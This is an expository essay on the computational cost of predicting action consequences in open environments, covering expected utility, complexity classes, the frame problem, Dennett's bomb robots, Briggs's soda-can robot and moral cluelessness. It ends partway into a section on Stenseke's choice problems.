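# The computational cost of predicting an action's consequences in open environments

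## What an agent must work out before it acts

Predicting what an action will cause takes computation, and the amount depends on how much of the world the prediction has to cover. Decision theorists, computer scientists and researchers in machine ethics (the study of how to build machines that act morally) have all faced this problem. A moral theory that ranks actions by their results is of little use to a machine that cannot work out those results in the time it has. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) counted the need to foresee effects among the sources of computational load on any machine that implements an ethical theory.

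A machine may well have an astronomical number of courses of action open to it without needing to examine them all. The usual worry that a conscientious machine cannot be built combines two claims, that there are too many courses of action to examine and that the machine would have to examine every one. Distinguishing these claims takes some vocabulary from decision theory and from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

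### States, actions and horizons

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. One example is a hospital robot that must deliver medicine to a patient while a nurse and a porter work nearby. A *state* describes everything relevant to the task at one moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open, whether the medicine is in its drawer, and whether the patient is in bed. An *action* takes the world from one state to another. This robot has ten actions: drive forward, reverse, turn left, turn right, open a door, call the lift, scan a label, speak, unlock the drawer, and wait. The *horizon* is the number of future steps over which the robot considers consequences, which is five in this example.

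In the simplest version of the task, the nurse and the porter are absent, the robot has a complete and accurate description of the state, and each action has one known result. A plan is then a sequence of five actions, and with ten choices at each step there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences. *Exhaustive search* means evaluating all of them before choosing. At a million sequences a second, this takes a tenth of a second and is certain to find the best plan, so exhaustive search is a sensible method in a world this small.

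"Best" needs a measure. Decision theorists attach a number, the *utility*, to each outcome according to how good it is. Where the outcome is uncertain they weight each utility by its probability and add up:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

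Suppose the lift gets the robot to the ward in one minute nine times out of ten, but sticks and takes ten minutes the other time. The corridor always takes three. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the lift's expected utility is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9 and the corridor's is −3, so the robot should take the lift. Now suppose this medicine must arrive within five minutes and the hospital scores a late dose at −100. The lift's expected utility falls to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9 and the corridor's stays at −3, so the robot should take the corridor, even though the probabilities have not changed.

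Calculating an action's expected utility takes only simple arithmetic, but someone must first list every possible state and assign each a probability and a utility. Uncertainty also means that a fixed sequence of actions is not enough. A robot should act differently if a lift sticks, for example, so its plan must branch on what it observes along the way.

### Tightly bounded contexts and open environments

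In a *tightly bounded context* the designer can list the possible actions, the relevant facts and the end point before the agent starts. Chess is the standard example. The rules specify the pieces, how each one moves and when the game ends, and nothing outside the board matters.

Exhaustive search can be impractical even in a bounded environment such as chess. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 lines of play after one move each, and nobody has searched the game to its end. An argument that open environments pose a special difficulty therefore has to rest on more than the large number of possibilities.

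Engineers who write planning software make much the same distinction, between a "closed world" and an "open world". The closed-world planner in *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) starts with a set of actions, the conditions each action needs, the effects each has, an initial state and a goal. It can fail when it meets a "situation", the paper's term for an unforeseen state of the world that may block a solution that normally works. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022) focuses instead on knowledge. Almost all existing programs for physical reasoning assume a complete specification of the starting state and of outside events, but an agent in an open world has to draw conclusions from knowledge with large gaps.

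An *open environment* is a setting where no one has listed in advance the relevant facts, the possible actions, the other actors or the effects. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as that of a poker player who cannot see the other hands but knows that they come from a deck of 52 cards and can in principle assign each one a probability. The robot in the corridor may meet a spilled bucket, a fire drill or a lost visitor, and it has no complete list of such possibilities, so the Σ in the formula no longer has a definite range. One response is to let the list grow, as in *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system for open-ended environments. Its agent builds a first symbolic description of the scene from images and the task, then adds objects and properties as it explores.

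When the nurse and the porter are back and the hospital is as unpredictable as a real one, the robot faces four demands that it did not face in its private world.

An agent must judge *information sufficiency*, which is whether it knows enough to choose well, given the time and effort needed to learn more. For example, an order may list a patient's bed, but if the order is two hours old, the patient may have moved.

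The agent must seek information where it has too little. The robot could scan the patient's wristband, query the ward's records or ask the nurse, but each takes time and may return a wrong answer.

An agent must infer what other people believe, want and intend, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. The porter is pushing a bed towards the same doorway, and whether he stops depends on whether he has noticed the robot and what he expects it to do.

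An agent must also predict the effects of its actions, including effects that are not part of its goal. If a robot leaves a patient's medicine on the bedside table and the nurse does not know it is there, she may fetch a second dose.

The need to seek information follows from the need to judge whether information is sufficient, since an agent that finds its information insufficient has to do something about it, though Wallach and his co-authors do not list it separately. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) describes some existing planners that ask a human when something unforeseen happens and others that consult an external knowledge source. In practice, the four demands overlap. To decide whether asking the nurse is worthwhile, the robot has to estimate what she knows, how likely she is to answer correctly, and what would happen if it interrupted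 her during a drug round.

### How fast the work grows

A single count, such as 100,000, is a poor measure of difficulty because next year's computer may be faster. Complexity theorists study how the count grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is *linear* when the work is proportional to n. To find one name in an unsorted list of n patients, a program reads at most n entries. Growth is *polynomial* when the work stays within some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Comparing every patient with every other, to find two with the same name, takes about n²/2 comparisons. Growth is *exponential* when each unit added to n multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The number of sequences open to the robot grows exponentially with its horizon, because each further step multiplies that number by ten. At a million sequences a second, checking them all takes nearly three hours for a horizon of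 10 steps and about three million years for a horizon of 20.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the same point with a salad bar. A diner wants the tastiest salad and can score each ingredient from −10 to +10. One quick method is to take every ingredient that scores above some threshold. This requires checking each ingredient only once, so the work grows linearly with the number of ingredients. But the method also combines sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which each score above 9 alone but −10 together. To be sure of finding the best salad, the diner has to score every combination. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so n ingredients give 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads, excluding the empty bowl. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to score at one per second.

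A diner who could judge a billion salads a second would finish the 30-ingredient bar in about a second, but would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. Adding ten ingredients multiplies the number of possible salads by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a diner who worked a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

If tasting is the only way to learn how good a combination is, even a clever diner must taste every salad to be sure of finding the best one, since any left untasted might be better. This argument depends on no unproven mathematics, but it does assume that there is no pattern in how ingredients combine. If a salad's score were just the sum of its ingredients' scores, the quick method with its threshold at zero would find the best salad. Real salads lie somewhere in between, as Stenseke allows. An experienced cook starts with a few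 ingredients that go well together, considers additions, and quickly arrives at something almost perfect, but has no guarantee that it is the best salad possible.

A problem is not necessarily hard just because one method of solving it is slow. Exhaustive search is slow because it checks all 2ⁿ salads, but another method might be faster. Showing that a problem is *intractable* requires showing that every possible method is slow. By the usual definition, a problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and intractable otherwise.

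The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out three conventions behind that definition which matter when applying it to a robot.

Complexity is a property of a general problem with infinitely many cases. Planning for any number of actions and steps can therefore be tractable or intractable, but neither term applies to a single case such as the robot's delivery, which has ten actions and five steps.

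The theory also measures time by the worst case, the largest number of steps a method needs on any input of a given size. A *worst-case result* therefore describes the hardest instances, and typical ones may need far fewer steps.

Finally, size means the length of the description. This definition affects whether many planning problems count as tractable. Twenty doors, each open or shut, take twenty facts to describe but have 2²⁰ possible states, a little over a million. A program that visits every state once takes time that is linear in the number of states but exponential in the length of the description. Tractability can therefore depend on how the designer chose to describe the world.

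### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that suffice to solve them. Strictly speaking, the classes contain yes-or-no questions, but most planning problems are easy to rephrase that way. For example, "What is the best plan?" becomes "Is there a plan at least this good?"

*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding out whether the robot can reach the ward on a given floor plan.

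*NP* contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. Suppose the robot has many wards to visit and must determine whether some route visits each ward once and returns to the pharmacy within 900 metres. A proposed route can be checked by adding up the distances. Finding one may require searching a great many routes, and no known method avoids a combinatorial explosion in every case. P lies inside NP, because if a problem is quick to solve, its solutions are also quick to check. The conjecture that NP is strictly larger than P, written P ≠ NP, is the most famous open problem in the subject.

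*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A limit on memory is less restrictive than the same limit on time because a program can reuse memory. To search all 100,000 sequences, the robot needs to store only the current sequence, the best one so far and their scores, and it can overwrite the rest. Many PSPACE problems involve deciding whether a player in a game has a move such that, whatever the opponent does, the player has a further move, and so on until the player wins.

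*EXPTIME* is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. The Stanford entry's example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board.

*NEXP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, and those solutions may themselves be exponentially long. It relates to EXPTIME as NP relates to P. For example, a rule book that gives the robot a separate instruction for every combination of twenty open or shut doors has over a million entries. Reading it through to check whether it works is a large task, and finding a good rule book may be a much larger one.

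Each complexity class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXP contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, but not that it is strictly smaller than NP or even PSPACE.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. A hard problem is at least as difficult as any problem in the class, and may be more difficult. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete* for it. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-complete. Stenseke classifies choosing the best salad as NP-hard.

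The strength of a hardness proof depends on the complexity class. If a planning problem is EXPTIME-hard, it has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this result rests on no unproven assumption. If the problem is NP-hard, it has no such algorithm unless P equals NP, and if it is PSPACE-hard, it has none unless P equals PSPACE. Most computer scientists expect both equalities to be false, but neither has been disproved.

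Concluding that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time requires an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, although writers often treat "NP-hard" and "exponential" as the same. That assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is now in doubt. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with a method that solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in less than exponential but more than polynomial time. OpenAI reported that it had verified the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program. A group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the work; Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the hypothesis. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation.

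If the result holds, NP-hard problems are still intractable in the formal sense, assuming P ≠ NP, but "intractable" covers a wide range of running times. For example, a hypothetical method that needs 2 to the power √n steps is slower than any polynomial-time method once n is large enough. But at n = 100 it takes 1,024 steps, while a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of its algebraic analogue. That conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain function of an n × n table of numbers, and theorists have regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The two proofs show that the number of operations grows faster than every polynomial. The minimum they establish is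 well below exponential, but the best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so the true number may still be exponential.

### Intractable and undecidable

An intractable problem has a method that always works but takes too long on large cases, while an *undecidable* problem has no method that always works, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run for ever, is undecidable. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that this result holds for machines of every design. The halting problem is also NP-hard, so calling a problem NP-hard does not imply that it can be solved.

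Undecidability means that no single procedure can answer every case correctly, but many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that prints one word and then exits clearly stops.

With ten actions, five steps and a finite list of states, the robot's problem is always decidable, because an exhaustive search must end. A problem can be undecidable only if something in it has no limit, such as the horizon or the number of possible states. A faster computer doesn't help with an undecidable problem, but it helps a little with an exponential one. If the computer is a thousand times faster, the robot can look three steps further ahead in the same time.

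## Arguments from thought experiments and philosophy

Most philosophical arguments about how much computation prediction requires go back to a puzzle about robots that plan by logical deduction. To predict the result of an action, such a robot needs to know which facts the action changes and which stay the same. In a 1969 paper, the early AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty that unchanged facts cause and named it the *frame problem*.

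### Facts that stay the same

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate the problem. Painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose a robot paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. The two rules logically imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. Anyone would nevertheless conclude that it is still blue.

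A designer can close the gap with *frame axioms*, statements such as "moving an object does not change its colour". But most actions do not change most facts, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these statements. If the hospital robot, with its ten actions, had to keep track of a thousand properties, it would need nearly 10,000 frame axioms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, could feasibly consider every frame axiom because its world contained so little.

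In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed one shortcut, which is to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett objected with the example of a midnight snack. If his definition of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, he would wrongly predict that the turkey on it stays in the kitchen.

Logicians wanted a rule of thumb, with an open-ended list of exceptions, that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy and others therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Simple versions of these logics failed even on simple cases, such as the Yale shooting problem, published in 1987. In this problem, someone loads a gun, waits,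 and then fires it at a victim. The victim should die, but a naive non-monotonic theory equally allows the conclusion that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Later theories avoid such mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

This solution lets a designer describe actions briefly, but it does not determine how much work the robot does after each action. Most programs handle that work with some variant of what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the records that the action affects. When the hospital robot unlocks its drawer, it changes the entry for the drawer and leaves the other 999 alone, so the work depends on how much has changed and hardly at all on how much the robot knows. The strategy occasionally misses a side effect. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard will update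 the cup's position, but may overlook a spoon inside the cup.

### Dennett's three robots

Dennett thought the logicians' puzzle was part of a larger one, which he explained with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

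R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while the robot is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The next model, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

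R1 failed even though it had every fact it needed. R1D1 failed because any set of facts has endless implications and it deduced them in no useful order. It would have saved its battery if it had happened to start with the contents of the wagon. R2D1's filter saved no time because the robot had to deduce each implication before rejecting it. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, who had made the same complaint about logical systems in general. Minsky argued that if a designer adds axioms about relevance, the system still derives all the unwanted theorems, and also derives statements about their irrelevance. Dennett concluded that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

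Better forecasts would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the one probability that matters before the bomb explodes. In the expected-utility formula, R1D1 has every P(s) but cannot compute the sum in time.

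The story makes this case look harder than it is. A program that records what each object is carrying can look up the wagon and immediately find both the battery and the bomb. That works because a programmer knew in advance that a wagon's load moves with the wagon. Some of Dennett's contemporaries hoped to give machines a large library of such stereotyped situations. Dennett described this as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems the machine was likely to meet. He observed that such programs did well when the world matched a stereotype but could not recover when it did not.

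### Deciding what is relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the wider puzzle "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In his view, any fact might affect an action's consequences, so nobody can rule one out in advance. For example, a football result could delay a delivery of medicine if celebrating visitors fill the lift.

Relevance also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then need to recognise which context it was in. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, argued that recognising a context requires picking out the relevant features of a still broader one, and so on without end.

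The obstacle is thinking of which facts to look up together, not storing a great many of them. Once someone searches for "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine can use its index to find every page that mentions both, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. Fodor asked how a machine would ever think of looking up those two things together.

McDermott replied that people do not solve this problem either. They often fail to foresee consequences that they had all the information to work out, as beginners at chess do, so it is unreasonable to demand perfection of a machine. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits does not explain where to draw the line between what to consider and what to ignore. This is a good answer if the aim is to explain how the mind works. An engineer has an easier task, since a robot with a crude boundary is useful as long as its mistakes are rare and mild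 enough. Dennett thought that people plan sloppily and avoid disaster by remembering what went wrong for others and by checking their progress as they go. R1 could also have checked its progress, and it would have seen the bomb if it had looked back at the moving wagon.

Philosophers disagree about how closely the wider puzzle is related to the original one. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in context. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, argues that philosophers' objections to computational models of mind are only superficially related to the original problem, which he calls a technical annoyance. Much of the puzzle's force also comes from picturing knowledge as a store of separate sentences, as R1D1's designers did, although some philosophers argue that it arises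 for neural networks too.

### Ethical theories and rules

Wallach and colleagues brought the frame problem into machine ethics. They list six kinds of theory that researchers have considered programming into machines:

- Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics
- Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow
- W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it
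- deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission
- utilitarianism
- the virtues

Wallach and his co-authors claim that a programmer who implements any of these theories will meet some version of the frame problem, because the machine has to understand human psychology, foresee effects and judge whether it knows enough. They make this claim in a single sentence, without working through each theory. They also cite Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) for the view that even a machine that follows duties or maximises utility may need emotional intelligence and other abilities beyond reasoning.

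Utilitarianism ranks actions by their results, so applying it requires prediction. A robot can follow a rule without prediction if the rule mentions only the robot's own actions, but not if it mentions their effects. A hospital robot can obey "Do not unlock the drawer before scanning the wristband" by checking its record of what it has done. To obey "Do not harm a patient", it has to predict what its actions will cause. Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm. To obey it, the hospital robot would have to predict what will happen to everyone nearby if it does nothing, and then look for an action that would help.

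Even a rule against causing harm can greatly reduce the computation a robot needs. Instead of comparing 100,000 sequences of actions to find the best plan, the robot can take the first plan that gets the medicine to the ward, predict its effects, and try another only if that plan would cause harm. The rule reduces the number of plans to evaluate, but each plan is as hard to evaluate as before, and R1 missed the bomb even though it considered only one plan.

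Rules that mention only actions don't require prediction at the time of acting because the designer has already done the predicting. They fail in situations the designer didn't foresee. For example, the wristband rule would prevent the robot from delivering an emergency dose to a patient whose wristband had come off.

Wallach and his co-authors proposed building a moral machine with LIDA, a computer model of human cognition in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for attention. The model broadcasts the winning information to all of the processes and selects an action five to ten times a second. They wanted the machine to consider as much ethically relevant information as possible in the time available. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars similarly proposed that the brain shares the job of judging relevance among many processes, so that none of them has to examine everything.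 Wallach and his co-authors acknowledged that no computer at the time could make sophisticated moral decisions, so their plan for doing this without exhaustive search had not yet been shown to work.

### A robot with one rule

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs imagines a robot whose ethics are too simple to go wrong. The robot is in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans and knows who owns each tower. Its only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. If it breaks the rule, the fault must lie in its beliefs about the room or the operator.

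The red tower belongs to someone who is absent. When the operator orders the first version, M1, to knock it down, M1 refuses. The operator then turns M1 to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans. Like R1, M1 lacks a rule connecting the action to its effect. A programmer can easily add one, but will then need others for a red tower hidden behind another tower, or for a neighbouring tower that might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the operator has many more ways to trick it. Briggs expected a "combinatorial explosion" that would paralyse a robot trying to consider them all.

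He did not count these tricks, and the robot may not have to consider them all. Four movement commands (straight, back, left and right) can make 4¹⁰, or about a million, series of ten commands. But M1 receives its commands one at a time, and before obeying each one it could check whether that movement would bring down the red tower. This check fails only if the damage becomes inevitable before M1 can detect it, as it would if the operator had M1 build an unstable tower next to the red one.

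The remaining versions concern the operator's honesty. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", can predict the effects of its movements but believes whatever it is told. When the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. GI-2 trusts its sensors over the operator, so the operator tells it that the owner has just given him the tower. No sensor can detect a change of ownership, so GI-2 also knocks the tower down. GI/PS-1 ("gullible idiot/paranoid skeptic") stops believing the operator as soon as he gives an unethical order. This defeats the dishonest operator but makes the robot useless to honest ones. For example, one user forgets which tower is which, gives a forbidden order by mistake, and then cannot explain the error because the robot no longer believes the user.

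To tell the forgetful operator from the dishonest one, the robot needs to determine whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. Briggs suggested that the robot could ask. If it replies, "But if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower," an honest operator has the chance to withdraw the command. But a dishonest operator can lie again, and the robot would be judging his honesty by his own statements. Briggs had no complete solution to this, but he suggested that a robot might keep a measure of how far it trusts each operator and use it to decide how much computation to use on checking for manipulation.

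Briggs shows that a trivial ethical rule can depend on difficult judgements about the physical world and other people. He wrote that nothing in principle prevents a solution, and he does not show that a machine cannot make those judgements. Because he offers no formal model of the operator's mind, his story also cannot be used to estimate how much harder the problem becomes with more operators.

### More people, more actions, longer horizons

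Brundage (2014) generalized such worries in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes him as arguing that the implications of an action become intractable to compute when there are too many agents, too long a time horizon or too many available actions. Brundage drew on *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), which places judging actions by duty and judging them by consequences in equivalent complexity classes.

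With ten possible actions at each step, the hospital robot alone could search all its five-step plans in a tenth of a second. If the nurse and the porter can also each do ten things at every step, each step can go 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways. Five steps can then go 10¹⁵ ways, which would take the same computer about 32 years to search. Ten actions is also unrealistically few for the robot. One of the ten was "speak", and a vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10³⁰ strings of ten words. If the robot's possible actions cannot be completely listed, an exhaustive search could not finish even with a horizon of one step.

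Brundage concluded that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the complexity of the world and the limits of computation. This is a modest conclusion, since people cannot guarantee their own good behaviour either. Showing that a machine cannot behave acceptably would require the further premise that it has to work out all the implications of its actions. But most of those implications make no difference to the decision. Nearly all of the 10¹⁵ ways the next five steps could go differ only in details, such as where the porter stands, that do not affect whether the patient gets the medicine.

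Yampolskiy defends a stricter standard for very powerful systems. He argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, so such systems should be judged by their worst case. The lack of a guarantee is a serious objection to building such a system if he is right about the stakes, but a much weaker objection to building a delivery robot whose mistakes a nurse can correct.

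### Effects that nobody can foresee

Moral philosophers raise a similar difficulty about long horizons. If the hospital robot takes the lift, a visitor may have to wait, miss her bus and meet someone she would otherwise never have met. Several generations later, different people may exist as a result. No computer could trace such effects, yet they could matter far more than a late dose of medicine under a theory that counts every consequence equally, however distant.

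A common answer is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The difference in expected utility between the two routes has two parts:

EU(lift) − EU(corridor) = F + R

F is the contribution of the effects that the robot can foresee, and R is the contribution of the remote effects that it cannot. In the first version of the example, F was −1.9 − (−3) = 1.1 in favour of the lift. Taking the lift might set off a chain of events that ends in a catastrophe, but so might taking the corridor, and the robot has no reason to think either more likely. If every remote possibility is equally probable whichever route the robot takes, R = 0, however large the possible effects are. The actual remote effects may still differ enormously between the routes, but the robot needs only their expected values, which cancel, so it can choose the lift without computing any remote effects.

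James Lenman attacked this answer in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, sparing her may have been a terrible mistake, but nobody at the time could have known. Lenman denied that ignorance of remote effects entitles anyone to treat them as equally probable. The principle of indifference, which says that it does, has a well-known flaw in that its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The probability that the visitor's delay will lead to a disaster is one half if the possibilities are disaster and no disaster, but one third if they are disaster, great benefit and neither. Lenman also argued that if remote effects dominate the total, the foreseeable ones provide only a very weak reason to act.

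Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) by distinguishing simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, for every story in which the lift leads to a catastrophe and the corridor does not, there is an equally plausible story with the routes reversed. It would be unreasonable to favour either, and a restricted principle of indifference is enough to make R zero. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good remote effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them, and Greaves did not think that such effects cancel. For example, giving bed nets to families at risk of malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad in the long run.

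The robot's choice of route is a case of simple cluelessness. A hospital's decision to buy a fleet of robots is closer to complex cluelessness, since the robots may free nurses to spend time with patients but may also leave fewer people who know the wards. More computation would not settle whether to buy them if the evidence needed to assign probabilities does not exist.

Cancellation therefore removes much of the work for everyday actions, provided that the agent can tell which remote effects are symmetrical. Some are not symmetrical, such as the slight encouragement that each course of antibiotics gives to the spread of resistant bacteria. A robot that assumed all distant effects cancel would ignore this. To notice such exceptions, an agent must judge which facts are relevant, and Fodor thought no machine could confine that judgement to a manageable set of facts.

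### Stories without a rate of growth

None of these thought experiments establishes how fast the computation needed for prediction grows. The bomb goes off before R1D1 finishes reasoning, but that could happen whether the time it needed was proportional to the number of facts it knew or exponential in that number.

Where the frame problem does yield a formula, the growth is only polynomial. Describing M actions and N properties takes about M × N frame axioms, so doubling both quadruples the number of axioms. A robot that rechecked every fact it knew after every movement would do work proportional to the number of facts each time. That may be far too slow for a robot with an enormous memory, but polynomial growth doesn't make the problem intractable.

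The number of effects an action has is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to predict them. Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe, but a program can represent that change in one short formula.

Dennett compared the frame problem to watching a stage magician and concluding from one's armchair that the trick is impossible. People do predict the results of their actions in time, as when they make a midnight snack, so any argument that nothing could do this must contain a false premise. The obvious candidate is the assumption that the agent has to consider everything it knows. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that "impossible" can mean that someone has proved a result from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to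 do that." Dennett's and Briggs's stories support at most the weaker claim. A proof would require a fixed description of the agent's actions, the facts it must track and how far ahead it must predict, and the stories don't give one for R1D1 or M1.

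## Proofs about predicting the effects of actions

Reynolds compared how much computation it takes to judge an action under hedonism, consequentialism and deontologism (the view that duties determine which actions are right). He described the situation by the number of agents (N), the number of actions open to each (M) and the number of steps in the horizon (L). For each theory he defined a "satisfaction condition", a test that an action must pass, and analysed how long a computer would take to apply it. He found that hedonism was less complex than the other two theories, which were equally complex.

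### Counting joint histories

If N agents act at once and each has M actions to choose from, any choice by one can accompany any choice by the others, so there are Mᴺ joint choices at each step. Over L steps, there are (Mᴺ)ᴸ = Mᴺᴸ joint histories. For the robot, the nurse and the porter, with ten actions each and five steps, this gives the 10¹⁵ histories that would take 32 years to search.

Later quotations of Reynolds give the running time as O(MNL), which means that, for large problems, the work grows no faster than a fixed multiple of MNL. Taken literally, this is polynomial, and MNL is only 150 for the hospital. But *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports the result as exponential time in the worst case for both consequentialism and deontology. The most likely explanation is that an exponent was misprinted as ordinary text, and the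 count depends heavily on which letters belong in the exponent.

| Formula | What it counts | Hospital (M = 10, N = 3, L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| M × N × L | Each agent's options at each step, taken singly | 150 |
| M × Nᴸ | Orders in which single agents could act, times one choice of action | 2,430 |
| N × Mᴸ | Each agent's own plans, ignoring everyone else's | 300,000 |
| (M × N)ᴸ | Histories in which only one agent acts at each step | 24,300,000 |
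| Mᴺᴸ | Histories in which every agent acts at every step | 10¹⁵ |

Of the formulas in the table, only Mᴺᴸ fits a ward where three parties act at the same time, and only Mᴺᴸ grows exponentially with the number of agents. Adding a doctor as a fourth agent multiplies Mᴺᴸ by 100,000, but multiplies (M × N)ᴸ by about four. Brundage's worry about too many agents is therefore much more serious on the Mᴺᴸ reading than on the others.

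Yampolskiy quotes an account of the model that also mislabels the complexity class, putting the evaluations in "NP or more specifically EXPTIME". EXPTIME contains NP, so it is the less specific label. Membership in EXPTIME only sets an upper limit on the time a problem needs. Sorting a list of names is in EXPTIME too, because any problem that can be solved in polynomial time can also be solved within exponential time. Showing that a problem requires exponential time takes a proof that it is EXPTIME-hard, and counting histories doesn't prove this.

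The right complexity class depends on how the other agents behave. If the robot knows exactly what the nurse and the porter will do, it can check a proposed plan quickly by simulating it, so deciding whether a good enough plan exists is in NP. If the robot needs a strategy that works whatever the other two do, the problem resembles a game and is in PSPACE, provided the horizon is at most polynomial in the problem size.

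More importantly, Mᴺᴸ is the running time of one algorithm, which lists every history separately. Suppose the ward has only 1,000 possible states, and the value of a history depends only on the states it passes through. Many histories lead to the same state, so the robot can merge them and keep only what it needs about each state. Each step then takes a million evaluations (1,000 states × 1,000 joint choices), and five steps take five million. At a million evaluations a second, the search takes five seconds instead of 32 years.

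This saving is limited because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of facts, as it did with the 20 doors, and a ward with only 1,000 states is very simple.

### Choosing when every outcome is known

Stenseke separates choosing an action from predicting its effects. In four problems, labelled C1 to C4, a "causal oracle" supplies the effects of the agent's actions without the agent having to compute them, so any remaining computation comes from the number of options.

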